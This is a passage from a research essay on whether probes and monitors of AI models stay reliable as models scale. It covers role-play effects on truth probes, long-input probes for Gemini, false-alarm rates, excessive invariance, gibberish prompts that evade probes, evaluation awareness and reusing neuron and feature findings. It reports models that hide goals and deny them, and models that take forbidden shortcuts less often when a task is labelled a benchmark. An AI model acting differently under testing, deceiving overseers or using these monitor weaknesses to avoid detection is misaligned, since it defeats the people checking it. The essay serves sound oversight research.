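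The model seems to have been playing a role. When Lampinen and colleagues replayed an argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth with the side the model was taking. Science fiction stories that the model had supposedly written at the user's request had much less effect than conversations in which it was a character. The model's answers also changed after the chakra conversation, with accuracy falling from 77.8% to zero on questions about chakras but only from 99% to 95% on general facts.

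An overseer who used general knowledge questions to test the probe during such a conversation would find nothing wrong, even though the probe would classify false claims about chakras as factual.

The reversal was strongest in the 27-billion-parameter model and somewhat weaker in the 12-billion one, while the 4-billion model changed little. So invariance fell as size increased on this kind of input, contrary to premise 1. Lampinen and colleagues note that the smallest model may be worse at using context. That would explain the trend, but an overseer's probe would still be less stable on the more capable model. The evidence comes from one model family and a few rather extreme conversations, and the "right" answer to some of the consciousness questions is open to dispute.

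These results are compatible with those of Hollinsworth and colleagues because the two studies define falsehood differently. Hollinsworth and colleagues look for statements the model treats as false, whereas Lampinen and colleagues label answers true or false according to the facts. If larger models keep better track of the role they are playing, their activations may indicate the character's beliefs more reliably and the truth less reliably.

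One of the fine-tuned models fits this explanation. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it to have a hidden goal when talking to one class of customer, and to deny having it. The probe detected these false denials with an AUROC of 99.7%. When the model made the same denial to other customers, the AUROC was 75%, and the probe caught only 2% of the denials at a 2% false-positive rate. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it talks to these other customers.

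The information may survive a reversal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* cites work in which context rotated and rescaled the truth direction without destroying it. A probe trained on a wide range of conversations might recover the information, but only if the training set includes the kinds of roles that users will later invent.

### Longer inputs and probes for Gemini

A probe that averages its scores over tokens can miss a harmful request in a long input, even when the model's representation of the concept is stable. Suppose the request is 50 tokens long and each of its tokens scores 4, while every harmless token scores −1. With ten harmless tokens around the request, the average score is about 3.2, well above a threshold of zero. If a user puts the same request inside 900,000 tokens of ordinary code, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe misses it.

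Taking the highest score instead would catch the request but cause false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold at random, about 59% of harmless inputs with 900,000 tokens would be flagged.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) ran into both problems while developing probes for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. All the probes in the table except the last were trained only on short inputs, and the harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

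| How the probe combines tokens | Harmful short inputs missed | Harmful long inputs missed | Harmless long inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Weighted average | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest-scoring ten-token window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Weighted average, trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

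The ten-token window works because one stray token is less likely to push the window's average over the threshold. Training on long inputs worked about as well but cost 22 times as much.

Solving the length problem did not make the probe reliable on other unfamiliar inputs. The ten-token version missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42.5% of those that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify the text itself, missed 13.5% and 20.7%. Combining the two worked best, with the probe deciding the clear cases and passing about 8% of inputs to Flash. This combination had a lower overall error than either alone, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes based on this work into use.

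These results from Kramár and colleagues use activations from only one Gemini model, so they can't show whether a larger model would have needed fewer fixes. A probe that takes a plain average of its readings would fail on long inputs in a model of any size, however invariant the model's concepts, because the averaging itself causes the failure.

### What a fall in recall costs

Harmful messages are rare in ordinary use, so even a good monitor's flags are mostly false alarms. Suppose that 100 of 1,000,000 messages are harmful and a monitor catches 90% of them with a 1% false-positive rate. It flags 90 harmful messages and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 112 is correct. For half the flags to be correct while the monitor still catches 90% of harmful messages, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.009%.

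If recall then falls to 60% on unfamiliar inputs, the monitor misses 40 harmful messages instead of 10. The total number of flags barely changes, falling from about 10,090 to 10,060, so an overseer who watches only that total won't notice the extra misses.

Drops this large do happen. One widely used deception probe had a published recall of at least 96% at a 1% false-positive rate, but recall fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected an error in how its threshold was set. The corrected probe missed about 23 more of every 100 harmful cases than the published figure implied.

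False alarms accumulate faster when a monitor checks every step an agent takes. In the SHADE-Arena test, the largest Qwen model's honest transcripts averaged about 31 steps. At a 1% false-positive rate per step, about 27% of such transcripts would contain at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The errors probably cluster, which would lower the figure. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false positives may be an obstacle in practice.

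A second check that uses more compute can sort the flagged messages, as in Google's combination of a probe with Flash, but it never receives the harmful messages that the probe has confidently passed. To measure those misses, an overseer has to regularly run known harmful messages through the monitor that match the styles, lengths and kinds of conversation users currently produce.

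## When invariance hides what an overseer needs

The argument that larger models are easier to oversee assumes that they learn to ignore only differences that don't matter to the overseer. A model that ignores differences that do matter, or that people would notice, could be harder to oversee. Overseers also want models to behave the same way in tests and in real use, which may be harder to achieve as models get better at telling the two apart.

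### When a model ignores a difference that matters

A network is excessively invariant when it gives the same activations to inputs that people would classify differently. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) write this as G(x) = G(x*) but o(x) ≠ o(x*), where G is the network up to some layer and o is the label a person would give. Most work on fooling classifiers concerns the opposite problem, in which a change nobody notices alters the classifier's answer.

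To find such inputs, they built an image classifier that can also run backwards. It turns an image into a list of numbers as long as the image. One thousand of these numbers are scores for the 1,000 possible classes, and only these scores determine the classifier's answer. They combined the scores from one photograph with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network in reverse. The resulting images looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. The classifier was about as accurate as the standard network VGG19, with an error rate of 29.5% against 28.7%. A conventional classifier, ResNet152, had the same flaw, although the scores matched only approximately.

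One explanation for why classifiers miss important changes in their inputs is the way they are trained. Training rewards a network for using any features that separate the labelled examples, and once a few features do this, training does little to make the network use others. Training a network to resist small alterations can make the problem worse. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, found that classifiers trained this way were more likely to miss changes that altered an image's true label.

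The same thing could happen with text. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant receives the message "Send me the medication list for patient 4417". In one conversation, the system prompt lists the sender as the patient's doctor. In another, it adds that the hospital withdrew this doctor's access yesterday. Imagine that one unit in the model tracks whether a request concerns medical records and another tracks whether the sender lacks permission:

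| Sender | Unit 1 (topic) | Unit 2 (no permission) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor with access | 1 | 0 |
| Doctor whose access was withdrawn | 1 | 1 |

A probe trained to separate requests for medical records from other requests learns the weights (1, 0). It gives both messages the same score, so the overseer can't use it to tell which one the assistant should refuse. It would still do very well on a test of invariance, because its score doesn't change with the wording, the language or the sender.

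But the model in this example still represents the distinction. A probe with weights (0, 1) would read it, just as one decoder can read an object's position from IT cortex while another reads its identity. Jacobsen and colleagues found something similar on a simpler task, where a network had to tell which of two spheres a point lay on. The original classifier missed some moves from one sphere to the other, but a new classifier trained on the numbers the original had ignored caught them.

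Their network can't lose information, because it can be run backwards. Language models nearly have this property too. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, prove that different prompts almost certainly produce different activations at the last token. The proof assumes random starting weights and smooth operations inside the model, and it does not cover quantization. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and never found two prompts with the same activations.

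A difference in activations can be too small to use. Suppose losing permission raises an activation by 0.01, while wording shifts it randomly with a standard deviation of 1. Requests with and without permission would almost never produce exactly the same activation, but a probe reading it would have an AUROC of only 50.3%.

The model also needs to receive the relevant fact. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) considers two situations that produce the same visible text, although the user has permission in only one of them. Any fixed rule based only on this text will be wrong in one of the situations. Guessing doesn't help, because a rule that answers "authorized" with probability p is wrong with probability 1 − p when the user has permission and p when the user doesn't. If the hospital keeps its permissions in a database outside the assistant's input, the activations are identical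 too, and no probe could tell the two doctors apart, whatever the model's size.

An overseer therefore has to test for authorization directly. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026) builds training examples by swapping the user's permission labels, so that the permissions are sufficient for the request, insufficient or missing. The same method could produce test cases for a probe. *ResidualAuth* (2026) suggests harder cases, such as a user who may view a file but not manage it, or one who received permission from someone who has since lost it. An announcement of new permission counts only if it arrives through an authenticated channel, so the same sentence can grant permission when an administrator sends it but not when a user does.

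### When a model's invariances differ from ours

A model can also be invariant to changes that would make an input unrecognizable to a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) developed a way to find such inputs without guessing what the model ignores. They record a network's activations for a photograph at one stage of processing. Then they adjust random noise until its activations at that stage nearly match the photograph's. The result is called a model metamer. Its activations at all later stages match as well, so the network gives the same answer for both images.

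If the network ignored only what people ignore, people would recognise the metamer as the same kind of object. In each experiment, about 20 participants sorted images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right 6% of the time. Metamers from early stages closely resembled the original photographs, and people could recognise them. Metamers from the latest stages mostly looked like noise, and recognition fell almost to chance for all ten standard vision networks. People were also much worse at identifying words from the late-stage metamers of two speech networks.

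Feather and colleagues then tried changing how the networks learned or processed images:

| Change | Effect on people's recognition of metamers |
|---|---|
| Larger training sets | Still near chance at the latest stages |
| Training without labels | Some gains at middle stages, still near chance at the end |
| Training on images with altered textures | No improvement |
| Training on images with random alterations | Little or no improvement |
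| Training on alterations designed to fool the network | Clear improvement, but still worse than for natural images |
| Smoothing images before shrinking them | Large improvement at middle stages, little at the end |

The first row matters most for scale. Larger training sets can make vision networks better at handling unfamiliar images, such as line drawings and silhouettes. Across 26 networks, however, this ability had no significant correlation with how recognizable the metamers were. More data can therefore make a network more tolerant of variation without making that tolerance more like a person's. Older vision models tolerated too little variation. Ghodrati, Farzmahdi and colleagues (2014) showed people images for 25 milliseconds each in *Feedforward object-vision models only tolerate small image variations compared to human*, and found that the models matched people's performance only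 when objects varied little in size, position and rotation.

Other networks also largely failed to recognize late-stage metamers. This is a problem for premise 3, that models form compatible concepts, because two networks that agree on photographs can disagree about images unlike any photograph. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (Lukas, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) tested a possible remedy, matching one image to several networks at once. Metamers made from a single network's late layers remained unrecognizable. Matching four convolutional networks together produced recognizable images, but matching four standard vision transformers together did not. The study used other networks rather than people to judge the images, and it compared network designs rather than sizes.

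Metamers partly fit Olah's prediction that concepts beyond human level would be crisp but alien, because a network sorts them into definite categories that make no sense to people. But Olah expected alien concepts to be useful to anyone who could learn them, and the invariances behind these metamers look more like accidents of training. Other networks don't share these invariances, and a different training method removes some of them.

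Researchers have found something similar in language models. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and McCabe (2023) replaced ordinary prompts with gibberish that made a model behave in much the same way, and the gibberish also worked on other models. According to *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs* (2025), models fine-tuned on instructions rewritten as unreadable strings do about as well as models fine-tuned on the originals.

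These prompts match a model's output rather than its activations, so they are not true metamers. *Evil twins are not that evil* (2024) cites work in which machine-generated prompts often followed different paths through a model's layers than comparable ordinary text did. A probe trained on ordinary requests might therefore miss a gibberish request that the model would carry out. Such prompts can also work on much larger models than the one they were found on, so an attacker could first look for one on a small open model.

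Ordinary users are very unlikely to send such inputs by accident, so a model's odd invariances may rarely matter in everyday use, but they matter when somebody searches for them. An overseer can search first by changing a harmless text until it becomes a harmful request while keeping the monitor's score the same. The overseer can then add these texts to the monitor's training data, but should check that this training doesn't make the monitor ignore small changes that matter, as it did in Jacobsen's image classifiers.

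### When a model can recognise a test

Overseers want a model to behave the same way in tests as in real use, which cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls "evaluation invariance". If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its results won't show how it behaves in real use. Scale may weaken this invariance, because a model must distinguish contexts to recognise a test, and one that represents context more finely has more opportunity to behave inconsistently.

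Researchers disagree about whether larger models recognise tests better. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used probes to separate test prompts from ordinary ones in 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. It reports that the probes' performance moved further from chance as model size increased, following a power law. But the analysis left out the Qwen models, which did not follow the trend, and the largest Gemma model was an outlier.

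*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) used the same 400 test questions on 11 models, including six sizes of Qwen 2.5 and three of Gemma 2. Manek also asked the models directly whether each question came from a test.

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Accuracy of the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.5 billion | 71.1% | 56.0% |
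| Qwen 2.5 | 1.5 billion | 79.1% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | 79.2% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | 69.0% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | 75.4% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | 73.0% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 | 2 billion | 75.6% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 9 billion | 66.0% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 | 27 billion | 58.6% | 50.7% |

Neither family's probe scores rise steadily with size, and Gemma's fall. The scores are also hard to interpret as evidence of recognition. In the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the best score came from the input to the first layer, before the model had combined information across tokens, so a probe there can respond only to which words a prompt contains.

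In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked 37 open models to classify conversations and found that AUROC rose weakly with model size, by about 7 points for each tenfold increase. Training a model to follow instructions added 5 to 17 points. The best model scored 71.4%, compared with 81.9% for people.

Much of this apparent recognition was sensitivity to format. Nayan and colleagues also used prompts in which some real requests looked like benchmark questions and some test questions looked casual. On these prompts, the best score fell to 62.2%, and one 9-billion-parameter Gemma model dropped from 67.6% to 50.8%.

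Larger models may depend less on format. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) reports that format and artificial-looking details made up more than 90% of the reasons models with fewer than 5 billion parameters gave for their answers, but only about 60% for models with 12 to 14 billion. Most of the larger models' other reasons concerned the purpose of the prompt or a benchmark the model remembered. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones. If they are, the larger models are less sensitive to format and more sensitive to context, and disguising a test as casual conversation will work less well on them.

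Leading models recognise tests fairly well. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured AUROCs between 76% and 89% for 12 models. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones, but this doesn't isolate the effect of size, because newer models also differ in training. The scores also depended on the method, and using the same questions for every model lowered some by up to 8 points. Recognition can also improve quickly. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

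Models can get better at recognising tests without behaving less consistently. In the study by Nayan and colleagues, models that were better at recognising tests tended to change their responses to harmful requests less when the framing changed (rank correlation −0.79). Controlling for model size barely affected this result.

Recent evidence from Anthropic's models is less reassuring. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that adding one line calling a task part of a benchmark cut the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment in a single environment. But cheema also cites Anthropic's finding that, in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked recognition of a test to a specific choice,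 compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about how much the model's behaviour changed, or whether it improved or worsened.

Reading activations can help here, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Anthropic describes this awareness in an earlier model, Mythos 5, as "not always verbalized". When Nayan and colleagues reworded test prompts, one model's accuracy fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe trained on the original prompts still had an AUROC of at least 98%. They also pushed the activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards "test" or "real use", which changed the success rate of harmful requests by up to 7.5 points. Random pushes had no such effect.

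A model that couldn't recognise tests would be easier to evaluate. If a model can recognise them, the overseer needs the difference between tests and real use to be readable from the model's activations but not to affect its behaviour. The overseer can check the behaviour by giving the model the same task with and without signs of a test and comparing how often it does something harmful.

### A checklist of distinctions

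General scores for invariance won't reveal any of these failures, so an overseer should list the distinctions that matter and build pairs of inputs for each one. The list will depend on what the model does, but it might begin like this:

| Distinction | What stays the same | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Authorized or unauthorized user | The request | The user's permission level, or whether it has expired |
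| Real permission or a false claim of it | The wording of the announcement | The channel it arrives through |
| Lie or honest mistake | The false statement | Whether the model knows the truth |
| Deception or fiction | The false statement | Whether the user asked for a story |
| True or false answer during role play | The role and the question | The answer |
| Test or real use | The task and its format | Signs of who will use the answer |

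The role-play pairs should include questions about the conversation's own topic, because the factuality direction can reverse there while general questions look normal.

For each new model, the overseer can then go through four steps:

1. Check that the model receives the fact that separates the two inputs.
2. Train a new probe on some of the pairs and test it on pairs from a different source. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for malicious requests scored 99.4% on familiar data and 0% on another dataset.
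3. Run the existing monitor on the same test pairs, and count how often it gives the harmful version the higher score.
4. Compare the model's behaviour on the two versions.

If only the new probe works, the monitor needs repair. If both fail, a non-linear probe or a probe on another layer may work. If those fail too, the overseer has to get the information from outside the model, for example by checking the hospital's permissions database before the assistant replies.

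A monitor that ranks every pair correctly can still fail in use. If losing permission raises its score by 1 but a change of topic can raise it by 5, there may be no single threshold that works for all topics. The overseer should also pool the pairs and measure how many harmful cases the monitor catches at the false-positive rate it will have in use.

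## Which interpretability findings to reuse on the next model

An overseer can reuse pairs of test inputs on a new model because they are text, but findings about the old model's activations are harder to carry over. Researchers may have spent months working out where the old model represents falsehood, which neurons respond to it and which components use it. They can't repeat all of that for every new model, so they have to decide which findings to assume still hold and which to recheck.

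The more specific a finding is, the more ways it can fail to hold on a new model. This table lists the claims from least to most specific.

| Finding about the old model | Example | Check on the new model |
|---|---|---|
| It represents a concept | Some layer separates true statements from false ones | Train a new probe on labelled statements |
| The concept appears at a certain depth | The separation is clearest halfway through the model | Probe layers throughout the model |
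| The concept has a certain direction | One set of probe weights reads falsehood | Test the old probe on labelled statements, with a mapping or anchors if necessary |
| A certain unit carries it | One neuron fires on false statements | Find the unit with the most similar activity, then switch it off |
| A certain circuit uses it | Two attention heads pass it on to the answer | Repeat the interventions that identified the circuit |

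### Concepts, depths and directions

A new model will usually represent a concept that the old one did if both were trained on similar text. Old probes failed on Duan's fine-tuned models and on GPT-OSS-20B, but newly trained probes could still detect the property.

Findings that something is absent from a model are less safe to reuse, because a larger model may make distinctions that a smaller one doesn't, as Bakker and Louizos suspect of their Llama models. For example, a larger model may be able to recognise a test even if researchers found no sign that a smaller one could.

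To compare models with different numbers of layers, researchers often give a concept's position as a fraction of the total depth. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) shows how well this works. In one task, models completed a sentence about two people by naming the one who receives a gift. The attention head that mattered most was in layer 8 of 12, layer 12 of 24 and layer 16 of 32 in three Pythia models of increasing size. Its relative depth was therefore about two-thirds in the smallest model and half in the others. In Qwen2.5, the head was in the last of 24 layers in the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but in the first of 28 layers in both the 1.5-billion and 7-billion-parameter models.

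The depth used on the old model is therefore a good place to start, but it doesn't justify skipping the other layers. Reading them all takes little extra compute, since one run of the model produces every layer's activations.

Directions mostly don't carry over between independently trained models unless the overseer uses a mapping or anchors, and even those can fail. A probe's labelled examples and design are easier to reuse than its weights. For example, Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same transcripts to train probes for every model.

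### Neurons that recur across models

Claims about single neurons are more specific still, but researchers can look for a neuron's counterpart in another model without labels. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, 2026) did this for neurons in the MLP layers, which process each token separately between the attention steps. They ran the same text, about 10 million tokens, through two models and correlated the activity of every neuron in one with that of every neuron in the other. They kept a pair only if each neuron's highest correlation was with the other.

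The neurons that remain are called Rosetta neurons. Correlation ignores the scale of activations, so a neuron that always fires twice as strongly as its counterpart still matches it.

The language models came from the Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5 families and had from about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. For each comparison, Dravid and colleagues took two models of similar size from different families. The number of shared neurons closely followed a power law:

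shared neurons = c × N^α

Here N is the average number of neurons in the two models, c is a constant that depends on their families, and α was between about 0.5 and 0.7. If α = 0.6, a pair of models with ten times as many neurons has about four times as many shared ones (10^0.6 ≈ 4), so the proportion of neurons that are shared falls to about 40% of what it was.

| Exponent α | Shared neurons after a tenfold increase in N | Their proportion, relative to before |
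|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as many | 32% |
| 0.6 | 4.0 times as many | 40% |
| 0.7 | 5.0 times as many | 50% |

The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons. Over that fiftyfold increase, an exponent of 0.6 means about ten times as many shared neurons, but their proportion of all neurons falls by almost four-fifths. Vision models with up to 5 billion parameters had similar exponents.

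The matching procedure did not create the trend. Untrained networks had few matches, and the number of matches did not rise systematically with network size. The trend disappeared when Dravid and colleagues misaligned the two models' inputs, but remained when they counted only neurons shared by three model families.

Their explanation is that features compete for a limited number of neurons. Giving a feature its own neuron reduces the network's errors in proportion to the feature's importance, but with diminishing returns. If the feature ranked r has importance r^−β, with β above 1, the best allocation gives the most important features neurons nearly to themselves (these are the "clean" features) and leaves the rest mixed together. A larger network uses part of its extra capacity to make clean features cleaner, so the number of clean features grows only as N^(1/β). An exponent of 0.6 corresponds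 to a β of about 1.7. The theory predicts growth slower than N for any β above 1, so it explains the shape of the curve but does not predict the exponent.

It also implies that shared neurons should become more selective as models grow. To test this in Pythia, Dravid and colleagues measured how strongly each neuron's output favours a few tokens over the rest of the vocabulary. The average rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the others. For vision models, they showed GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated each neuron and asked whether the neuron responded to a single coherent feature. The share of "yes" answers rose with model size for shared neurons and fell for the others.

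This may help explain why Zimmermann and colleagues found larger vision models no easier to read. They picked units at random, and if the readable units are a shrinking minority, a random sample can miss the improvement.

Larger Pythia models also had shared neurons for more specialised material, especially code and mathematics, although all the Pythia models trained on the same text. One shared neuron in Pythia-6.9B responded to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used it to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages, with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 means no misses and no false alarms). A JavaScript-responsive neuron without a counterpart in OPT scored 0.09, and random selection scored 0.06. This comparison uses one hand-picked pair of neurons, so it doesn't show how selective shared neurons usually are.

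The power law comes from comparisons between models of similar size, so it doesn't show how many of a small model's neurons reappear in a much larger successor. Two neurons can also be each other's best match even when their correlation is fairly weak. Before reusing a finding about a neuron, an overseer should check how strongly it correlates with its match in the new model, compare the inputs that activate each neuron most, and switch off the new one to see whether the output changes as expected.

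### Dictionary features and training seeds

Many researchers switched from studying neurons to studying the features of sparse autoencoders, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things and each feature is supposed to respond to only one. Each feature has encoder weights, which determine when it is active, and a decoder vector, which is the direction it adds when the autoencoder rebuilds the model's activations. But the autoencoder is itself trained, starting from random weights set by a number called the seed. A feature that disappears when the seed changes is a poor candidate for reuse on another model.

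Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared dictionaries that differed only in their random seed. Because features have no fixed order, they paired each feature in one dictionary with a unique partner in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with encoder weights and once with decoder vectors. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times and both similarities were at least 0.7.

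On one layer of Pythia-160M, two dictionaries of 32,768 features shared 42% of their features. With nine dictionaries, about 35% of features still appeared in only one. In Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features shared 30%. The lower overlap may not be due to model size, because the larger model also had the larger dictionary, and larger dictionaries shared less even on the same model. Longer training increased the overlap.

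Many of the unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activity well, but it had no counterpart in the second dictionary. On average, features that recurred in more dictionaries had better descriptions, but a convincing description doesn't guarantee that a feature will recur.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results. They trained 96 dictionaries on one layer of GPT-2 and counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if that dictionary had a decoder vector with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature's own. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's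 predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation.

Even the unstable features together covered roughly the same region of activation space across seeds, but each dictionary divided it up differently. For example, suppose one three-dimensional dictionary has the features (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another has (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No feature in the first has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any feature in the second, so none of them counts as shared. Yet both sets cover the whole space, and a linear probe can read the same information from either. An overseer could therefore still detect a concept in such a region even if none of the individual features reappeared.

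Gerasimov and colleagues also trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights. Hardly any features were stable, but their automatic descriptions could still score well. Reproducibility is the better check here because it detects when a dictionary has nothing meaningful to describe.

Training many dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to predict from a single dictionary which of its features would recur in others. They used six simple statistics, such as how often a feature is active and how similar its decoder vector is to its ten nearest neighbours. On Pythia-70M, the prediction had an AUROC of 86.9%, compared with 61.0% for activity alone. Features in crowded regions recurred more often, although Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite.

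The same predictor scored 81.9% on Pythia-410M, close to the 83.1% scored by a predictor trained on that model. On GPT-2 it scored 41.4%, worse than guessing, but rescaling the statistics to suit the new model raised the score to 77.2%. The predictor helps an overseer decide which features in a new dictionary to trust, but these results don't show that any feature from the old model exists in the new one.

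Researchers can't compare dictionaries from different models by their decoder vectors, because the numbers in each vector refer to one model's own coordinates. They can instead compare when features are active on the same text, as with neurons. According to Lim and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found in 2024 that the overall arrangement of features recurs across models, especially in the middle layers. This gives an overseer reason to look for a feature's counterpart in the new model, but the overseer still has to find it. Features that recur in several dictionaries for the old model are a sensible place to start, since a feature that depends on the seed may have no counterpart even if the two models are very similar.

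### The return to neurons

Studying neurons doesn't require training a separate dictionary, so the results don't depend on a second random seed. In late 2026 several researchers argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published in October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and Cammarata does not yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%.

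Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1, the image classifier in Olah's argument about the valley of confused abstractions. Almost none of the neurons in the original design's last layer were easy to interpret. Design improvements raised the share to 99% or more, with no change in size or training data. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were all interpretable. Small versions had one neuron for cars in general, while large ones had separate neurons for many kinds of car.

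If that holds generally, small networks have coarse concepts rather than confused ones, which contradicts the valley. It would also make findings harder to reuse, because one neuron in the old model may correspond to several in the new one, and an overseer who finds only the closest match would miss the others. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure comes from preliminary audits whose results depend on what counts as one job.

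*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through a few of its many components, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, by only 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random passages with 95% accuracy.

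*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, tested how the first result changes with model size. It measured the share of neurons that 23 models needed for each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The other three families of conventional models showed the same pattern, with the number rising 1.4-fold to sixfold. A larger model's neurons may therefore be easier to read, but researchers may still have more of them to read for each token.

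*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, November 2026) suggests that neurons had seemed confusing because earlier work mostly looked at what makes a neuron fire rather than what it adds to the model's output. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. These inputs are otherwise unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

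Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Each fact was spread over many neurons, but most of those neurons represented something related to it.

These results show that researchers can describe neurons within a model, but not whether the same neurons appear in the next one. Dravid and colleagues found that a shrinking share of neurons recur. The evidence for reuse is better when the new model is an update of the old one. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap report that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired during the original training. They also used neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. These detectors generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than trained classifiers. For a new generation of models,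 the overseer would have to choose the neurons again, but could do so without labelled examples if automated descriptions are good enough.

### Circuits and the design of attention

A circuit finding depends on the components, the connections between them and the computation they carry out, so a change in any of these can invalidate it. Venkatesh's study of Pythia and Qwen2.5 indicates that a model's design can matter more than its size. An attention head finds relevant earlier tokens by comparing a "query" with each token's "key", then copies the corresponding "values". In Pythia, every head has its own keys and values, while Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set to save memory.

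Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until the model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. The tasks were naming the person who receives a gift, continuing a repeated random sequence, and recalling facts that every model in the family knew. The table shows how many removals each took.

| Model | Names | Repeated sequences | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
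| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The difference between families is large, but neither family shows a steady trend with size on all three tasks. (Venkatesh's text gives eight removals instead of one for the smallest Qwen model on facts.) But the families also differ in training data and tokenization, and the prompts for the factual task had different formats. Venkatesh accepts that isolating the effect of grouped-query attention would require matched models trained with and without it.

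The counts also favour Qwen because each removal disrupts more heads. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, 12 heads share two sets of keys and values in each layer, so removing one set disrupts six heads. Six removals can then affect up to 36 heads, more than the 22 that Venkatesh removed from Pythia-1.4B in the repeated-sequence task. Qwen's advantage on that task may therefore come entirely from how removals are counted. The counting method can't explain the result on the factual task, where one removal in Qwen had as much effect as 50 in Pythia.

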